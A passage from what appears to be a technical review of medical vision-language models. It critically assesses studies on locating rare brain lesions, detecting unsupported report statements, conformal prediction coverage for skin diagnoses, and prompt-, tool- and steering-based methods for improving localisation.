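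| Presentation | Breast ultrasound | Chest X-ray | Colon polyps | Kidney CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | +0.8 | +6.0 | −3.5 | −0.3 |
| Bounding box | −0.8 | +6.3 | −3.5 | −3.3 |
| Crop | −4.7 | +9.7 | −7.5 | −6.0 |
| Calipers (measuring marks) | −0.8 | +14.7 | −6.0 | 0.0 |

Cropping to the correct region gave worse results than the overlay on three of the four image types, so a low score after cropping does not prove that the crop was in the wrong place. Better localisation is also unlikely to explain the large gains on chest X-rays, because the masks in that set cover the lung fields of every patient, healthy or not, and do not show where the disease is. Something else about the marks must have affected the answers.

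Even a correct mask can lead a model to change a right answer to a wrong one. On the chest X-rays, true masks changed the answers of a fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 from wrong to right on 8.1 per cent of the questions and from right to wrong on 5.7 per cent. Accuracy rose by only 2.4 points, although nearly 14 per cent of the answers changed.

Huang and colleagues therefore keep the answer the model gave without a mask and have the model choose between it and the answer it gave with the mask. This helped only after training on pairs in which exactly one answer was right. When they prompted the model to choose without this training, accuracy fell on all four image types. The full system, which also chooses how to present the mask, replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 3.7 per cent of all questions, averaged over three test sets. A model that always accepted the answer it gave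 with the mask did so on 6.0 per cent.

Models can also use information about location without relying on a crop. Farooq, Taj and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Lens for Improving Medical Vision-Language Models*, trained models on whole images together with coloured and masked versions, then tested them on the original images alone. LLaVA-Med's accuracy on closed SLAKE questions rose from 75.0 to 79.2 per cent. The training method and the network changed too, so the extra images may not account for the whole gain. Because the models answer from the whole image, a misplaced box cannot crop out the lesion.

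### Unsupported statements in reports

Even when a written report contains no boxes, the image should support each statement in it. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "visually irrelevant hallucination" for a statement that the image contradicts or does not adequately support. The term does not cover findings that the model failed to mention.

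Their detection method, CLEAR, edits a small part of the image to test whether a phrase depends on it. Suppose a model reports fluid at the base of the right lung. CLEAR proceeds as follows:

1. It splits the report into short phrases that a reader could check against the image.
2. Another model, MAIRA-2, boxes the region that the phrase seems to describe.
3. CLEAR blurs that region and leaves the rest of the image alone.
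4. The original model writes a new report from the blurred image, with the same instructions.
5. CLEAR checks whether the phrase about fluid is still there and whether its wording has become negative or less certain. It also measures how much the match between image and phrase has weakened.
6. It combines these signals into a risk score between 0 and 1.

If the new report no longer mentions the fluid, the phrase probably depended on the blurred region. If the report still mentions it, the model may have written the phrase without relying on the image, or it may have used evidence elsewhere in the image. MAIRA-2 may also have boxed the wrong place and left the fluid visible. The test for unsupported statements therefore depends on accurate localisation. When MAIRA-2 finds no region, CLEAR blurs the whole image, which shows only whether the phrase depends on the image at all.

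In one example, a model wrote that the heart was normal in size, although the radiologist's report described it as enlarged. CLEAR gave this phrase a risk of 0.80. It gave a risk of 0.25 to a correct statement about the same X-ray, that there was no fluid or air around the lungs.

CLEAR had an AUROC of 79.8 per cent on reports that MedGemma generated for MIMIC-CXR, a large chest X-ray collection, compared with 76.6 per cent for the best earlier method. It therefore ranks a random supported phrase as riskier than a random unsupported one about a fifth of the time. Zou and colleagues also built a controlled set of 100 supported phrases and 100 near-copies with one detail changed, such as the side of the body, the severity or the finding itself. CLEAR scored 80.1 per cent on this set for reports and 82.1 per cent for answers to questions.

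These scores do not directly measure whether a phrase depends on a region of the image. For the naturally written reports, two language models labelled each phrase by comparing it with a reference report, so the labels record whether the phrase is correct. A model that always writes "the ribs appear intact" will usually be correct, even though the phrase does not depend on the image. Blurring the ribs would reveal this because the phrase would not change, but the labelling models would still mark it as supported.

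Negative and normal statements account for 80 per cent of CLEAR's false alarms and 87 per cent of the hallucinations it misses. They are hard for CLEAR to check because blurring a normal area, such as a clear lung base, removes no finding. They are also very common in radiology reports, so these shares alone do not establish that CLEAR handles them worse than other statements.

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the edits do not prove what caused a phrase, and that the method does not yet cover three-dimensional scans. Blurring, masking and adding noise gave almost the same scores, which they see as a sign of robustness. A control with an unrelated region of the same size, like the one Lotfinia and colleagues used, would show how much the choice of region matters.

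### Prediction sets and coverage

A model would do less harm if it flagged the answers that were likely to be wrong, but the reliability scores in *Dynamic Decision Learning* greatly overstate the accuracy of the boxes. For classification, there is a statistical method with a formal guarantee, but the guarantee usually holds only on average across all patients.

The method returns a prediction set, which is a list of plausible diagnoses, instead of a single diagnosis. Coverage is the share of cases in which the list contains the right one. Suppose a hospital has 950 patients with common diseases and 50 with rare ones. If the sets cover 92 per cent of the common cases and half of the rare ones, they contain the right diagnosis for 874 + 25 = 899 of the 1,000 patients. Overall coverage is then 89.9 per cent, just short of a 90 per cent target, even though the sets omit the right diagnosis for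 half of the patients with rare diseases.

One common way of building the sets starts by ranking the diagnoses from most to least probable and adding up the probabilities. Here is an invented example for a skin lesion:

| Diagnosis | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Mole | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Melanoma | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Actinic keratosis (sun-damaged skin that can become cancerous) | 0.10 | 0.95 |
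| Harmless keratosis | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The method includes every diagnosis whose running total is at or below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, the set contains mole and melanoma but not actinic keratosis. The developer chooses the threshold that would have included the right diagnosis in, say, 95 per cent of a calibration set of cases with known diagnoses. This procedure is called conformal prediction.

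The guarantee requires the new cases and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning they behave like random draws from the same pool. A new camera or a different mix of patients can break this condition. Even when the condition holds, common diseases supply most of the calibration cases and so largely determine the threshold.

Using a separate threshold for each disease solves the second problem, but the standard formula needs at least 19 calibration cases of a disease to guarantee 95 per cent coverage for it. With fewer, the threshold becomes infinite and the disease appears in every prediction set.

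### Protecting the worst-covered disease

Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, studied this problem in skin images. They calibrated four frozen CLIP-type models on HAM10000, a set of close-up images taken with a dermatoscope (a lit magnifier). They then tested the models on ISIC 2019 and on PAD-UFES-20, a set of clinical photographs taken without a dermatoscope.

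On ISIC 2019, an existing method, LCP-VLM, used with BiomedCLIP, achieved 96.4 per cent coverage overall but only 77.0 per cent for actinic keratosis. Actinic keratosis had 374 test images, while two diseases with better coverage had only 91 and 104. Giving extra protection to the rarest diseases can therefore miss a more common disease with poor coverage.

Their method, CALCoDe, tests coverage on held-out HAM10000 images and selects the diseases with coverage below 90 per cent, plus any with fewer than ten usual-looking examples. For each of these diseases, it calculates a separate threshold from other images and uses that threshold if it is higher than the ordinary one. This can add diagnoses to a set but never remove any.

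CALCoDe can also defer, passing the case to a clinician without offering a diagnosis. It defers if an image looks less familiar than about 95 per cent of a reference group from HAM10000. Depending on the model, it measures familiarity by signs such as a low top probability or disagreement between differently worded prompts.

The table compares CALCoDe's results with those of three earlier methods, averaged over the four models. An answer counts as narrowed if the method rules out at least one diagnosis without deferring.

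| Method | ISIC 2019: coverage of the worst-covered disease (%) | ISIC 2019: narrowed answers (%) | PAD-UFES-20: coverage of the worst-covered disease (%) | PAD-UFES-20: narrowed answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conf-OT | 18.7 | 100 | 50.7 | 100 |
| sTACP | 92.6 | 20.4 | 82.1 | 38.2 |
| LCP-VLM | 86.4 | 28.6 | 98.9 | 0.8 |
| CALCoDe | 97.0 | 18.4 | 98.9 | 0.3 |

CALCoDe was the only method to reach 95 per cent coverage for the worst-covered disease with every model on both collections. On PAD-UFES-20, however, it deferred an average of 32.1 per cent of the images and listed an average of 4.99 of the five possible diagnoses for the rest. It narrowed the diagnosis for only 0.3 per cent of the images, or about six out of 2,106, so it was little more useful than always listing all five diseases, which would have given perfect coverage.

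Deferral rates ranged from 0.9 per cent with OpenAI's CLIP to 83.2 per cent with BiomedCLIP. CLIP's sets also contained nearly every diagnosis, so its low rate does not mean that it coped better. Akhtar and Tanveer conclude that recalibration cannot restore distinctions that the frozen model does not make.

Deferral did not improve coverage in these tests. Without it, average coverage of the worst-covered disease was 98.3 per cent instead of 97.9, and no cases were passed to a clinician. Deferral could matter more for diseases outside the list, for which no set can contain the right answer. The ISIC 2019 test included 2,212 images of such diseases, but the coverage figures exclude them.

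The guarantee for protected diseases holds only for new images that are exchangeable with the calibration images. The coverage measured on the two outside collections is not guaranteed at another hospital. These results concern only classification, and the study did not test boxes or brain MRI.

### Measured harm and plausible harm

The experiments above measured wrong answers, unsupported phrases and missing diagnoses, but not harm to patients. Chen and colleagues call left-right confusion clinically dangerous, which is plausible because a doctor who trusted the box could examine or treat the wrong side. But they tested only models, and a doctor who also looked at the scan might notice the mistake. Frequent false boxes, such as those on NOVA, could also waste a doctor's time or lead to unnecessary tests.

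Experiments with simulated AI advice have found that doctors are less accurate when the advice is wrong. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI result in the first session and sham results in the other three, with and without a box. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the results wrong, eight as false alarms and four as missed findings.

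These errors concern whether a finding is present, not where it is, and even a good system can perform differently on the two. *Localization-adjusted diagnostic performance and assistance effect of a computer-aided detection system* tested commercial software, not a VLM, on 1,050 chest X-rays. The software distinguished images with consolidation from those without it very well, with an AUROC of 0.96. When it also had to mark the right place, its measured performance varied substantially with how much overlap the test required, but stayed high at the lowest overlap the study considered clinically relevant.

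To measure the harm from a misplaced box alone, researchers would need to give doctors a correct finding and move only the box. Comparing the doctors' decisions when the box is correctly placed and when it is misplaced would show how often they follow the misplaced box.

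## Improving localisation without changing the model's weights

Users who cannot retrain a VLM can still reword the prompt, show the model other images, give it tools or run it several times. Changes like these have raised localisation scores on NOVA, in one case from 24 to 58 per cent. But the gains vary widely between models, some changes make the bounding boxes less accurate, and a method that doesn't change the weights may still need labelled scans.

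### Searching for a better prompt

Dynamic Decision Learning (DDL) searches for a better prompt before it scores any boxes on altered views. Li and colleagues set aside 100 NOVA images with their true boxes for this search, which works as follows:

1. Gemini 3 Flash receives the plain prompt, which asks for boxes around "any abnormal areas", and writes five variants. One might tell the model to act as a neuroradiologist, and another to check the scan for asymmetry step by step.
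2. The model under test runs every prompt on the 100 images, and software calculates each prompt's mAP.
3. Gemini receives the best and worst prompts, at first three of each, and writes a new one. If any of the worst prompts scored no better than the plain prompt, Gemini has to work out what hurt them. If all of them beat it, Gemini combines their strengths.
4. The software scores the new prompt, adds it to the record and returns to step 3. It stops when the top three scores are almost identical.
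5. DDL keeps the prompt with the highest score.

For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, the search arrived at a prompt with instructions to act as an expert radiologist and give tight boxes, along with examples such as tumours and cysts. It scored 0.23 on the development images, compared with 0.21 for the plain prompt and 0.20 or less for three earlier rewrites. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the best published example scored 0.13 and the plain prompt 0.12.

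Differences this small on 100 images could be due to chance, and choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours prompts that scored well by luck. The results on the other 806 NOVA images are therefore much better evidence. The table gives mAP in per cent at three IoU thresholds.

| Parameters | Plain, 0.25 | DDL, 0.25 | Plain, 0.5 | DDL, 0.5 | Plain, 0.75 | DDL, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
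| 3 billion | 22.1 | 29.8 | 8.8 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| 7 billion | 28.6 | 36.9 | 13.5 | 20.6 | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| 32 billion | 40.6 | 45.4 | 20.8 | 26.6 | 5.8 | 9.6 |
| 72 billion | 41.1 | 50.0 | 24.5 | 30.1 | 6.5 | 10.7 |

DDL improved every score. At the strictest threshold, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 3.6 to 7.5, which Li and colleagues highlight as a relative gain of 105 per cent. The absolute gain is less than four percentage points, and the final score is still very low. The same model gained more than eight points at the loosest threshold.

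With DDL, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the plain 72-billion-parameter model at every threshold. However, DDL needs eight runs per image, so if the computation per run is proportional to the number of parameters, the smaller model with DDL needs about 3.5 times as much computation as one run of the larger model.

The same study tested another automatic prompt search, which, like DDL, used Gemini 3 Flash, but without the altered views. With the largest model, it reached 47.1 per cent at the 0.25 threshold, so a better prompt could account for about six of the nine points DDL gained there. At 0.75, it scored 6.4 per cent, slightly below the plain prompt.

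The gain at 0.75 therefore probably comes from the reliability scores, which rank the better boxes first. A user who examined every box regardless of score would not benefit from this part of the gain.

### Other prompts and fine-tuning

Li and colleagues also tried handwritten prompts and two kinds of training on the same 100 images they used for the prompt search. The table shows mAP on NOVA, in per cent, at the 0.25 threshold.

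| Method | 3 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 22.1 | 28.6 | 40.6 | 41.1 |
| Chain of thought | 9.2 | 10.0 | 18.2 | 27.0 |
| Role-play as a neuroradiologist | 22.6 | 29.2 | 15.0 | 46.6 |
| Strict rules on position and format | 24.4 | 23.7 | 34.8 | 20.4 |
| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | 22.5 | 28.7 | 39.5 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.3 | 36.0 | – | – |
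| DDL | 29.8 | 36.9 | 45.4 | 50.0 |

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason in steps before it answers, more than halved the scores of the three smaller models and cut the largest model's by a third. The results do not separate badly placed boxes from replies the software could not read, so formatting errors may explain part of the drop. Newer models with built-in reasoning may have the same problem. *Sage-Med* (2026), a large evaluation from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, found that switching on reasoning modes did not close the gap between models' medical text skills and their performance on images.

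The role-play prompt raised the largest model's score by more than five points but lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's by about 25 points. A prompt that improves one model's results can therefore make those of another from the same family much worse, and a hospital without labelled scans would struggle to tell whether the prompt had helped or hurt.

Li and colleagues conclude that when data are extremely sparse, stabilising a model's answers works better than training it. On NOVA, however, DDL beat full fine-tuning by only 1.5 points with the smallest model and 0.9 points with the next smallest. DDL's lead was larger at the strictest threshold, where the 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.5 with DDL and 4.4 with fine-tuning.

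On BTD, the collection of three common tumour types, fine-tuning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 34.8 to 57.8, while DDL reached only 38.3. This training also used just 100 images, so a small number of labels does not by itself make fine-tuning fail. The variety of diagnoses is a more likely explanation, because 100 images give many examples of each of three tumours but cannot include most of NOVA's 281 diagnoses.

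The LoRA comparison is weak because Li and colleagues used the same learning rate, one millionth, for LoRA and full fine-tuning, although LoRA usually needs a much higher one. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores moved by no more than 0.1 points at any threshold, so the training had hardly changed the model. They also did not report results for a fine-tuned model given altered views, although users could combine the two.

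### Lesions missed on the unaltered scan

DDL can find a lesion that the plain prompt missed, but only if the new prompt finds it on the unaltered scan. DDL uses the boxes from that scan as anchors and discards any box that appears only in the altered copies.

The algorithm does not remove false boxes either. Li and colleagues write that DDL "progressively suppresses unstable detections" in their example images, but that would require a cut-off, and the algorithm doesn't have one.

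Li and colleagues also tested a method without anchors. It groups overlapping boxes from all eight runs and takes the median position of each group, so it can include a lesion that the model missed on the unaltered scan. With the smallest model, it scored 32.6 per cent against DDL's 29.8 at the 0.25 threshold, and 18.5 against 15.0 at 0.5. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 25.3 at the 0.25 threshold, well below DDL's 36.9. Dropping the anchor may help a weak model that often misses lesions on its first attempt, but they do not report how many lesions each method found.

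### Comparison with healthy scans

Radiologists judge a scan by comparing it with the many healthy scans they have seen. WALDO, the method that Kainz and colleagues tested on NOVA, gives the model healthy scans so that it can make a similar comparison. The prompt contains the patient's scan beside a healthy one, with an instruction to mark whatever looks abnormal or different.

WALDO chooses the healthy scans from a pool of 30. An image encoder, DINOv2, converts each scan into a set of patch vectors, and WALDO measures how far apart two sets are. It projects the vectors onto a random direction, which turns each vector into a single number. It then sorts each scan's numbers and compares the two lists in order. If the patient's patches give 4, 1 and 2 and the healthy scan's give 3, 5 and 1, the sorted lists are 1, 2, 4 and 1, 3, 5. The squared differences are 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.67.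 WALDO combines the results over 100 directions and gives more weight to patches with more varied features.

Kainz and colleagues write that this distance preserves spatial structure, but sorting discards each patch's position, so any information about position has to come from the vectors themselves.

WALDO performed better with healthy scans of middling similarity than with scans from the most similar tenth, reaching an mAP of 43.5 per cent at the 0.3 threshold, compared with 35 per cent. Kainz and colleagues suggest that differences from a very close match are too subtle for the model to detect, while a poor match makes normal variation look like disease.

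The model makes five such comparisons. Where boxes overlap strongly, the software keeps only the one with the highest confidence. A lesion the model missed in one comparison can therefore still appear in the result, which is not possible with DDL's anchors.

| Model | Patient's scan only | With healthy scans |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 36.4 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 36.3 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 20.4 | 32.0 |
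| GPT-4o | 19.0 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18.1 | 38.0 |

The figures are mAP in per cent at the 0.3 threshold. Four of the five models improved, but the size of the gain is uncertain for three of them. Gemini's figure of 38.0, for example, has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 52. The largest model did worse, and Kainz and colleagues suspect that it confused the healthy scan with the patient's.

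A randomly chosen healthy scan did not help Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which scored 35.8 per cent with it. Examples of artificial lesions with correct boxes did much more harm, lowering the score to 15 per cent. Extra images therefore do not always help, even when they show the model correct answers.

WALDO needs no lesion labels to run, but Kainz and colleagues compared several settings on NOVA and describe no separate development set. If they chose the settings by their NOVA scores, the method would probably score a little below 43.5 per cent on new scans.

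### Viewer tools

Radiologists adjust the display while they read a scan. *GAZE* gives a model simple tools for doing the same. The model can zoom in, crop, change the contrast, outline edges or compare the left and right halves of the image. It can also use windowing, which spreads a narrow range of brightness over the whole greyscale so that faint differences become visible. Two more tools search PubMed, a database of medical abstracts, and Open-i, a collection of published medical images with captions.

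In each of up to ten rounds, the model decides whether to call a tool or give its final answer. If a reply is in the wrong format, the software prompts the model to correct it.

Zooming can make the model misplace a box, because coordinates in the enlarged view differ from those in the original scan. Suppose a lesion's left edge is 300 pixels from the left of the original. If the model enlarges the right half, which starts at pixel 240, to twice its size, the edge appears at pixel 120. The prompt therefore tells the model to restore the original view before giving coordinates, and the software repeats this instruction near the end if the model has not done so.

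The next table shows mAP at the 0.3 threshold, followed by the percentage of correct first diagnoses. The models received the image and the patient's history but not the expert's caption.

| Set-up | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 29.4 / 16.9 | 23.9 / 32.2 | 39.1 / 20.4 |
| Several turns, no tools | 27.6 / 13.5 | 29.5 / 33.0 | 38.5 / 17.9 |
| Search only | 32.4 / 14.3 | 26.6 / 32.3 | 20.9 / 23.3 |
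| Viewer tools only | 31.2 / 14.2 | 46.8 / 31.9 | 42.1 / 19.3 |
| Viewer tools and search | 31.2 / 13.3 | 58.2 / 34.9 | 43.2 / 19.8 |

Gemini 3 Flash's localisation score rose from 23.9 to 58.2, but the first figure excludes the 308 of 906 runs that failed, and the remaining 598 images may have been easier or harder than the rest. The model scored 29.5 with several turns and no tools, and only two runs failed in that setting, so 29.5 is a safer baseline. The gain over that baseline is still almost 29 points.

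More time to reason does not explain the improvement, because several turns without tools gave no significant gain over a single pass on the images where both runs succeeded. Search without viewer tools did not help Gemini 3 Flash place its boxes either, but adding search to the viewer tools raised the score from 46.8 to 58.2. *GAZE* does not establish why the two work better together. A published example may show the model what to look for, which it can then check with the viewer tools.

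Tools help only if a model uses them, and frequent use does not guarantee a large improvement. Gemini 2.0 Flash used tools in only 8.2 per cent of cases and showed no measurable improvement, while Gemini 3 Flash made 11.8 tool calls per case. Two other versions of Qwen3.5 called tools about as often as Gemini 3 Flash, but their boxes improved much less than Gemini 3 Flash's. The larger version, with 397 billion parameters, still scored 57.6 per cent with all the tools. The published results omit its single-pass mAP, but the small improvement suggests that much of that score did not depend on the tools.

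The scoring method may also inflate these results, because false boxes ranked below a correct one do not necessarily lower an image's score. Counting false boxes would show whether an agent that inspects a scan ten times also produces more of them.

### Gains on rare and common conditions

*GAZE* reports that tools help disproportionately with rare conditions, which is true of the relative gain but not of the gain in percentage points. For diagnoses with at most three images in NOVA, the share of cases in which Gemini 3 Flash drew a box with an IoU above 0.3 rose from 17 to 58 per cent, a gain of 41 points. For diagnoses with ten or more images, it rose from 25 to 68 per cent, a gain of 43 points.

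Unlike the mAP scores, these figures count failed runs as misses. About a third of the single-pass runs failed, so the starting rates are too low. If the failures were spread evenly over the images, the starting rate for the rarer group was about 26 per cent among successful runs (17 / 0.66).

| Images of the diagnosis in NOVA | Reported, single pass | Reported, all tools | Corrected, single pass | Corrected, all tools |
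|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 3 | 17 | 58 | 26 | 59 |
| 10 or more | 25 | 68 | 38 | 69 |

After this correction, the gains are 33 and 31 points, so tools seem to have helped both groups by about the same amount. The rarer group remained about ten points behind. The correction would be wrong if failures were more common in one group, which cannot be determined from the published figures. The groups are also based on how often a diagnosis appears in NOVA, not on how many people have it.

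### Retrieved text that moves the box

In one NOVA case, the patient had MELAS, an inherited mitochondrial disease that causes stroke-like episodes. In a single pass, Qwen3.5-122B misdiagnosed it as glioblastoma but drew a good box (IoU 0.68) around the bright area in the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

The model then received the search tools and retrieved abstracts describing where MELAS usually appears. It corrected the diagnosis to MELAS but moved the box towards the white matter beneath the cortex, a location the abstracts emphasised. The IoU fell to 0.05, although a test that scored only the diagnosis would have recorded an improvement.

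Across NOVA, search raised the same model's diagnostic accuracy from 20.4 to 23.3 per cent but nearly halved its localisation score, from 39.1 to 20.9. *GAZE* attributes this drop to the retrieved text overriding the visual evidence. The MELAS case fits that explanation, but one case cannot show that it holds across the whole collection. The search tools also return other patients' images, so the model may sometimes have given coordinates from those images instead of from the scan it had to mark. Testing the model with irrelevant abstracts of the same length, and no images, would help separate these explanations.

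With all the tools, including the viewer tools, Qwen3.5-122B's localisation score recovered to 43.2, but its diagnostic accuracy fell back to 19.8 per cent. With search alone, Gemini 2.0 Flash drew slightly better boxes but made fewer correct diagnoses, the opposite of Qwen's pattern. The trade-off therefore depends on the model, and a hospital that adds a search tool would need to test both localisation and diagnosis.

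Having the model finalise the box before it searches might avoid the conflict. The MELAS case would then have ended with both the right diagnosis and a good box. But the model could no longer use search results to decide where to place the box, and using them this way may be part of the reason Gemini 3 Flash did so well with all the tools.

### Retrieval for diagnosis alone

The strongest evidence that retrieval helps with rare brain diseases is for diagnosis only. In *Learning to Reason About Rare Diseases Through Retrieval-Augmented Agents*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a system called RADAR on NOVA. RADAR works from the patient's history and the expert's written description of the scan, so it does not have to locate the lesion.

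In RADAR, a language model first lists ten possible diagnoses and writes questions that might help decide between them, each with a keyword. For each keyword, RADAR fetches five articles and five cases from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, and splits them into short passages. The model answers each question using the five passages that match it best, then chooses one main diagnosis and four alternatives.

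Retrieval raised top-1 accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points in all five models that Kim and colleagues tested. GPT-4o reached the highest accuracy, rising from 49.9 to 54.4 per cent. Letting several copies of a model debate the diagnosis without retrieval gave smaller and less consistent gains, and made GPT-4o slightly worse.

*GAZE* credits RADAR with raising GPT-4o's accuracy from 24.2 to 54.4 per cent, but the lower figure comes from Bercea and colleagues' original test of NOVA. In Kim and colleagues' own test, GPT-4o scored 49.9 per cent without retrieval. Retrieval therefore added only 4.5 points, and the rest of the apparent 30-point gain comes from other differences between the two studies.

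Kim and colleagues describe RADAR's accuracy as comparable to that of neuroradiology residents, who diagnosed 48 to 52 per cent of cases correctly. The residents read only 25 cases, so those two figures differ by one case. RADAR relied on an expert's description of each image. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and call direct interpretation of the image an open challenge.

Access to the reference site may also limit the method. *GAZE* did not use Radiopaedia because the site's terms required permission for automated AI use.

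### Steering a frozen segmentation model

A method can also intervene inside the network without changing the weights. VGRefine does this by redirecting the model's attention, but its tests scored answers to questions rather than bounding boxes. *Steering to the Point* (Zhaksylyk, Christmann and Fritz, 2026) worked with segmentation models. Its medical tests used Medical-SAM3, which outlines whatever a text prompt names, such as "left kidney".

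They noticed that one click inside the right structure often corrected a bad outline. This suggested that the model could outline the structure but that the text alone did not lead it there. Their method, cross-modal activation steering (CMAS), tries to reproduce the effect of a click without anyone clicking on the new scan:

1. An expert outlines the structure in five images.
2. The software runs the model on each image twice, once with text alone and once with text and a simulated click. It adjusts the click's internal representation over 40 steps to improve the outline.
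3. It subtracts the activations, the network's internal values, of one run from those of the other. The average difference over the five images is the steering vector, V.
4. On a new scan, the user supplies only text. The software replaces the activations h at one point in the network with h + αV, where α sets the strength of the correction.

To choose where to add the vector, the software tries 54 points in the network. At each one, it builds the vector from four of the images and tests it on the fifth.

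The results use the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. It runs from 0 to 1.

| Collection | Text alone | CMAS | LoRA | Text and a real click on the test scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs, CT (RAOS) | 0.553 | 0.642 | 0.593 | 0.595 |
| Teeth and jaws, CT (ToothFairy2) | 0.016 | 0.132 | 0.287 | 0.202 |
| Organs, muscles and bones, MRI (MRISegmenter) | 0.463 | 0.513 | 0.490 | 0.562 |

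A "real click" here is a random point the software chose inside the true outline. CMAS improved all three scores, but the dental score remained very low, and LoRA did better there with the same five images per structure.

On the abdominal CT scans, CMAS improved results mainly by reducing confusion between structures, especially between left and right. On the dental scans, the model missed fewer structures entirely with CMAS, but often marked the wrong tooth or bone instead. CMAS hardly changed how often the model outlined an organ that was absent from an abdominal CT slice, whereas LoRA made this error more common. Zhaksylyk and colleagues note that their vectors come from clicks on structures that are present, so the vectors do little to suppress false positives.

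None of these medical tests involved rare lesions, and the method may transfer poorly to them. A steering vector can hold a separate value for each part of the image, so it may partly encode where a structure usually lies. That would help the model find a kidney but could mislead it about a lesion that can appear anywhere. CMAS also needs five outlined examples of each target, and many diagnoses in NOVA have three images or fewer.

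Another version may suit rare disease better. A doctor clicks three times on the target in one slice, and the software uses a vector from that slice to steer the model on the rest of the scan. This raised the dental score from 0.016 to 0.201. The doctor has to find the abnormality first, so the method could speed up outlining but would not prevent a missed lesion.

### Newer models with zoom and annotation tools

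The NOVA results above come from models available by April 2026. Later tests of newer models used other images, but they are relevant to whether viewer tools will keep helping.

*Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026), which is not specific to medicine, gave models a zoom tool and let them choose where to look. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 could do better this way than when software cut the image into fixed tiles. Gemini 3.8 and Qwen3-VL failed because their coordinates were unreliable across zoom levels. A newer model is therefore not necessarily safer with a zoom tool. Software that converts coordinates back to the original image could remove simple conversion mistakes, but not errors in the coordinates the model gives.

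*nnInteractive Agent* (2026) tested the coding agents Codex and Claude Code as annotators of three-dimensional images. On a CT scan with an adrenal tumour, both scored about 0.9 out of 1, compared with 0.82 for a baseline given a single point. On an MRI scan with a bladder tumour, the agents scored between 0.71 and 0.77, below the single-point baseline's 0.81. VoxTell, which works from a text prompt, scored 0.86.

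Each of these results comes from a single scan, and the agents knew which target to mark. NOVA's localisation task is harder in this respect because the model first has to find what is wrong.

### Labels, cost and correctable errors

The methods differ in what they require before use, how much work they add for each scan and which mistakes they can correct.

| Method | Labels or other material | Work per scan | Errors it could correct | Errors it may leave or add |
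|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDL, by Li and colleagues | 100 scans with boxes | 8 runs | Misses caused by a poor prompt; poor ranking of boxes | Lesions missed on the unaltered scan; false boxes that recur |
| WALDO, by Kainz and colleagues | 30 healthy scans | 5 comparisons, about 25 seconds | Normal anatomy marked as disease; lesions missed in some comparisons | Very small or diffuse lesions; differences caused by a poor match |
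| *GAZE* | None | Up to 10 rounds, with 6 to 12 tool calls in models that used the tools | Lesions too small or faint in the original view | Boxes moved by retrieved text or drawn in a zoomed view |
| RADAR, by Kim and colleagues | Expert description of each scan | Several text requests and searches | Wrong diagnoses | All localisation errors |
| CMAS, by Zhaksylyk and colleagues | 5 outlined images per structure | 1 run with an added vector | Structures that the model can outline after a click | False alarms; confusion between similar structures |

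CMAS adds almost no computation per scan, but preparing it for one structure takes about 210 runs on the five images to build the vectors, most with an extra backward pass to adjust the click, and another 270 to choose where to add the vectors. It also needs access to the network's internal values, which the makers of closed models do not provide. The other methods only need to send requests to a model, so they could work with closed models, although Li and colleagues tested DDL only on the open Qwen2.5-VL.

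DDL can process its eight views at the same time, so eight runs don't have to take eight times as long as one. A model with viewer tools needs the result of each tool call before it can make the next. The resulting delay matters less for a difficult case that a doctor will study for half an hour than for every scan in a busy emergency department.

DDL and WALDO both improved Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which allows a rough comparison. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, DDL raised its mAP from 24.5 to 30.1 per cent and WALDO from 23.4 to 26.3. DDL's gain was about twice as large, but it learned from 100 labelled scans from the same collection. The two studies may also calculate mAP differently.

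Stable errors are harder to catch because DDL's reliability scores do not detect them. If a model always marks an eye socket as a lesion, WALDO could help, because the healthy scan also shows an eye socket there. The tool that compares the two halves of the image might also help, since both sockets normally look alike.

Comparing the two halves of the brain would hinder the model in the case of the 15-year-old boy with calcium deposits deep in both halves. If the deposits are symmetrical, subtracting one half from the other would remove much of the disease from view. Comparing his scan with a healthy one would still reveal the difference, provided the healthy scan used a similar MRI sequence and showed the same part of the brain.

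## Training models to locate rare conditions

Unlike a better prompt or a zoom tool, training can teach a model what a disease looks like, if there are enough examples. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on 100 images helped far more with three common brain tumours than with NOVA's many diagnoses.

The main objection to training is that too few labelled images of rare diseases exist. Kainz and colleagues report more than 7,000 rare diseases affecting 300 million people. That averages about 43,000 patients per disease worldwide, or roughly five in every million people. A hospital serving a million people could not collect 100 scans of such a disease. If 100 scans of each of the 7,000 diseases were collected, specialists would have to mark 700,000 images.

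To get round the shortage, some researchers add artificial lesions to scans of healthy brains, some convert existing outlines into bounding boxes, and others replace the boxes with the reports radiologists already write.

### Medical training without boxes

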